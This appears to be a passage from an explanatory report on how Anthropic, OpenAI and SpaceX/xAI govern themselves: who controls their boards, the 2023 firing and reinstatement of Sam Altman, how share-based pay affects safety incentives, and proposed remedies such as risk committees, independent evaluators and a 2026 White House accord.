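The trust has its own enforcement problem. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, who serve one-year terms and elect their successors. The trust agreement is not public, but Anthropic's lawyers have said that the company and large, long-standing shareholders can sue to enforce it. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, describes this arrangement as curious, since shareholders might sue trustees who cost them money but have little reason to sue trustees who let the company do something profitable and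 unsafe.

### OpenAI and SpaceX

| Developer | Who elects the board | Who can enforce a public mission |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The trust elects four directors, and the founders' share decides the other three | Shareholders with at least $2 million of shares |
| OpenAI | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation | Mainly the attorneys general of California and Delaware |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk, in practice | Nobody, because it has no legal duty to pursue one |

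OpenAI started as a nonprofit. In October 2025 it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the shares. Microsoft held about 27 percent. The Foundation appoints the directors of the business and can remove them.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states, negotiated conditions before they let OpenAI restructure. On safety questions, the directors of the business may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee can stop a model's release. On paper, the directors' duty is stricter than Anthropic's, and public officials can enforce it.

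The Foundation, however, is less independent than Anthropic's trust. At the time of the change, the Foundation and the business had almost the same board members, including Sam Altman, although OpenAI agreed to separate the boards slightly within a year. Foundation directors who thought the business was being reckless would mostly be criticizing decisions they had helped make.

The Foundation also gains when the share price rises. If it owned 26 percent of the company in the launch example, launching would make it about $21 billion richer on average. It would use the money for charity but still have a reason to want the launch. Anthropic's trust has no shares with a claim on profits. The company's separate Public Benefit Fund owns about 5 percent of Anthropic, but those shares have no voting rights.

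Companies owned by foundations are common in Denmark. McDonnell and Rozenshtein report that such companies generally earn as much as ordinary ones, often with somewhat less risk. According to *Amoral Drift*, though, the foundations resist commercial pressure better when their directors are separate from the company's managers, and OpenAI's structure looks weakest on this separation.

SpaceX, which owns xAI, has no comparable check. Musk reportedly held more than 82 percent of the votes after the June 2026 listing. If its directors tried to stop him from releasing a model, he could replace them. At Anthropic, Dario Amodei would need at least three other founders to agree before he could use their share of the votes, and even then he couldn't remove the trust's directors unless the employees joined in.

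### The removal of Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board fired Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. A nonprofit controlled the whole company at the time, so no shareholder could overrule the board. The votes to remove him came from three outside directors, who owned no shares in the business, and from Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist.

Altman's firing was reversed within five days. Greg Brockman, who had chaired the board, resigned in protest. Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars and supplied OpenAI's computing power, offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who followed them. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave. OpenAI also proposed a merger with Anthropic that month, which Dario Amodei turned down, according to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic's Meteoric Rise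 in the A.I. Boom* (2025). Altman returned as chief executive, and most of the directors who had fired him left the board.

Many of the employees had a lot of money at stake. They were about to sell shares to investors led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital, at a price that would value OpenAI at more than $80 billion, up from $29 billion in a sale earlier in 2023. An employee expecting $2 million from the new sale would have received about $725,000 for the same shares at the old price. After the firing, some investors pulled out and considered valuing the shares at zero. The sale went ahead in February 2024, after Altman had returned.

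The directors and the staff both lacked information from the start. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later said that the board had learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter. The directors gave the staff almost no explanation for the firing, so employees couldn't evaluate the decision when they had to choose whether to support it or stand by a leader they knew.

The episode helps show whether directors with full legal power and no shares can uphold an unpopular decision, but it reveals little about whether a board would stop a dangerous model. According to OpenAI's summary, an outside law firm that reviewed the firing found that it resulted from a breakdown of trust and not from concern about product safety.

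### Staff and suppliers with shares

*Amoral Drift* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic protected themselves against the wrong people. Both companies limited the power of ordinary shareholders, but they also gave shares, or rights to future profits, to employees and suppliers they couldn't do without. The chapter calls these employees and suppliers "superstakeholders" because they want profit as much as any investor and can also cripple the company by leaving. Work stops if the engineers leave or the cloud provider cuts off its servers, but not if an investor who is angry with the board sells their shares.

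Developers were short of cash, so they paid employees and suppliers in shares. According to the chapter, employees on fixed salaries and suppliers expecting cash would prefer a safer, steadier company, but payment in shares makes both groups want riskier and more profitable choices.

The events of November 2023 broadly fit this argument, since employees and Microsoft defeated the board while ordinary investors played a smaller part. But the chapter's claims about motives are explicitly speculative. The employees may have been loyal to Altman, or thought the board had behaved badly. People on fixed salaries might well have signed the same letter, because his firing threatened to destroy their employer. The episode therefore doesn't distinguish the effect of owning shares from that of being very hard to replace.

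Owning shares can make an employee's threat to resign less convincing, because people who leave usually give up the shares they have not yet earned. OpenAI employees risked little by threatening to resign in 2023, because their shares looked as though they might soon be worthless and Microsoft was offering them jobs.

Weiss puts less weight on how the company pays people. He points out that anyone who controls the money, computing power or knowledge a start-up needs has informal control over it, whatever its legal documents say. Outside directors who care only about the public may still give in if the alternative is the company's collapse. This explains what happened in 2023 without assuming anything about what the employees wanted.

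He also overlooks competence. Outside directors may have fewer conflicts of interest than founders, but they also know less, so they can miss a danger or mishandle one they find. OpenAI's board handled the firing badly, though it had some inside knowledge because the chief scientist was on its side at first. The directors seem to have been worst at predicting how the staff and Microsoft would react, and a better understanding of AI wouldn't have helped much with that.

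Staff can use the same power to make a company more careful. If 700 engineers threatened to leave over an unsafe launch, the chief executive would probably have to listen. OpenAI lost several safety researchers in 2024, including Jan Leike, who moved to Anthropic. But they left a few at a time, and the company carried on without them.

Anthropic buys computing power from Google, Amazon and Microsoft, so no single supplier has the hold over it that Microsoft had over OpenAI in 2023. Amazon and Google own non-voting shares in Anthropic. If the trust's directors fired Dario Amodei, his supporters might not need to threaten to resign, because on thezvi's reading the founders and employees could vote to overrule the trust. A vote would be less chaotic than a walkout, but trustees who expect to lose it may never try to fire him.

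The chapter suggests raising money in ways that would let developers pay more of their staff in cash. A company could issue bonds that it has to repay only if it fails to meet its public goals. It could also borrow cheaply from lenders who support its mission, with debt that turns into shares if the company abandons that mission. The new shares would dilute everyone else's, so employees and investors would lose money by pushing the company to abandon its mission.

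The main obstacle is finding enough lenders willing to accept low returns. Anthropic no longer has that excuse, since it has enough money to pay many of its people entirely in cash. But it would have to persuade them to accept this while rivals offered shares that might triple in value.

### What could strengthen a board

Paying directors in cash would remove a small conflict of interest. After four years of Anthropic's $325,000 annual stock awards, an outside director would have $1.3 million of shares if the share price held steady, and would gain about $106,000 on average from the launch in the example. That could influence a retired professor, but it probably wouldn't influence Reed Hastings, the billionaire co-founder of Netflix and Anthropic's lead independent director. The trust could refuse to elect anyone who won't take cash, and a stock exchange could require cash pay at every listed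 developer. But the OpenAI directors who owned no shares still lost their confrontation with management, so directors would also need some way to survive one.

An independent risk committee could make sure that warnings reach the board before a crisis. Anthropic has a safety and risk committee with two members, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, both elected by the trust. Liddell bought about $5 million of shares in the listing, so the committee is not free of financial interest. American law already requires large banks to have a risk committee with an independent chair and at least one expert in managing risk, and the Federal Reserve enforces the rule. Congress could require the same of AI developers, but it would also have to decide whether the committee could stop a launch, as OpenAI's can, or only advise against one.

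Outside auditors would give directors information that doesn't depend on the chief executive. Anthropic has agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Their value depends on who hires them, what they may see and whom they may tell. American law requires a committee of independent directors to hire a company's financial auditor, and a separate body inspects the auditor's work. Nothing comparable exists for AI safety. If management chooses the evaluator and can end the contract, the evaluator has a reason to soften its criticism to keep the work.

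A law could require evaluators to report serious concerns to the trust, the OpenAI Foundation or a regulator at the same time as they tell management. California already makes large developers publish their safety plans, and its attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. A company that expects to gain billions from an early launch could treat such a penalty as a minor expense, but a public finding that it broke its own safety plan would hurt it more.

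Public reporting of conflicts of interest would help outsiders judge decisions like OpenAI's dealings with companies in which Altman has invested. The SEC can enforce this at listed companies, but its rules on personal dealings cover mainly directors, executive officers, large shareholders and their families, so they may not cover a senior researcher who approves a model and owns part of a supplier. While OpenAI remains private, the attorneys general who oversee its Foundation are better placed than the SEC to demand the information. Investors who learn about a conflict may still have no votes to act on it.

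McDonnell and Rozenshtein suggest letting the government appoint one or a few directors. These directors would not depend on the founders for their seats, and they could tell regulators about problems that companies would prefer to keep quiet. The government couldn't run the company with so few votes. But officials may want faster progress for military reasons, and McDonnell and Rozenshtein warn that governments in an arms race could become the most dangerous actors. They also worry that regulators who approve of a company's structure will watch its products less closely.

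Several of these ideas appear in the accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed with President Trump at the White House on September 29, 2026. The Associated Press reported that the companies agreed to police themselves through internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord morally binding and said he would appoint someone to oversee it, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

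Existing law might punish a company that lied about following the accord. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and shareholders can sue if a false statement misled them. Government agencies could also write the same promises into their contracts and stop buying from a developer that broke them. Of these penalties, a company that openly withdrew would face only the loss of some contracts. At Meta and SpaceX, the chief executive also has enough votes to replace the directors who would oversee the new board committee.
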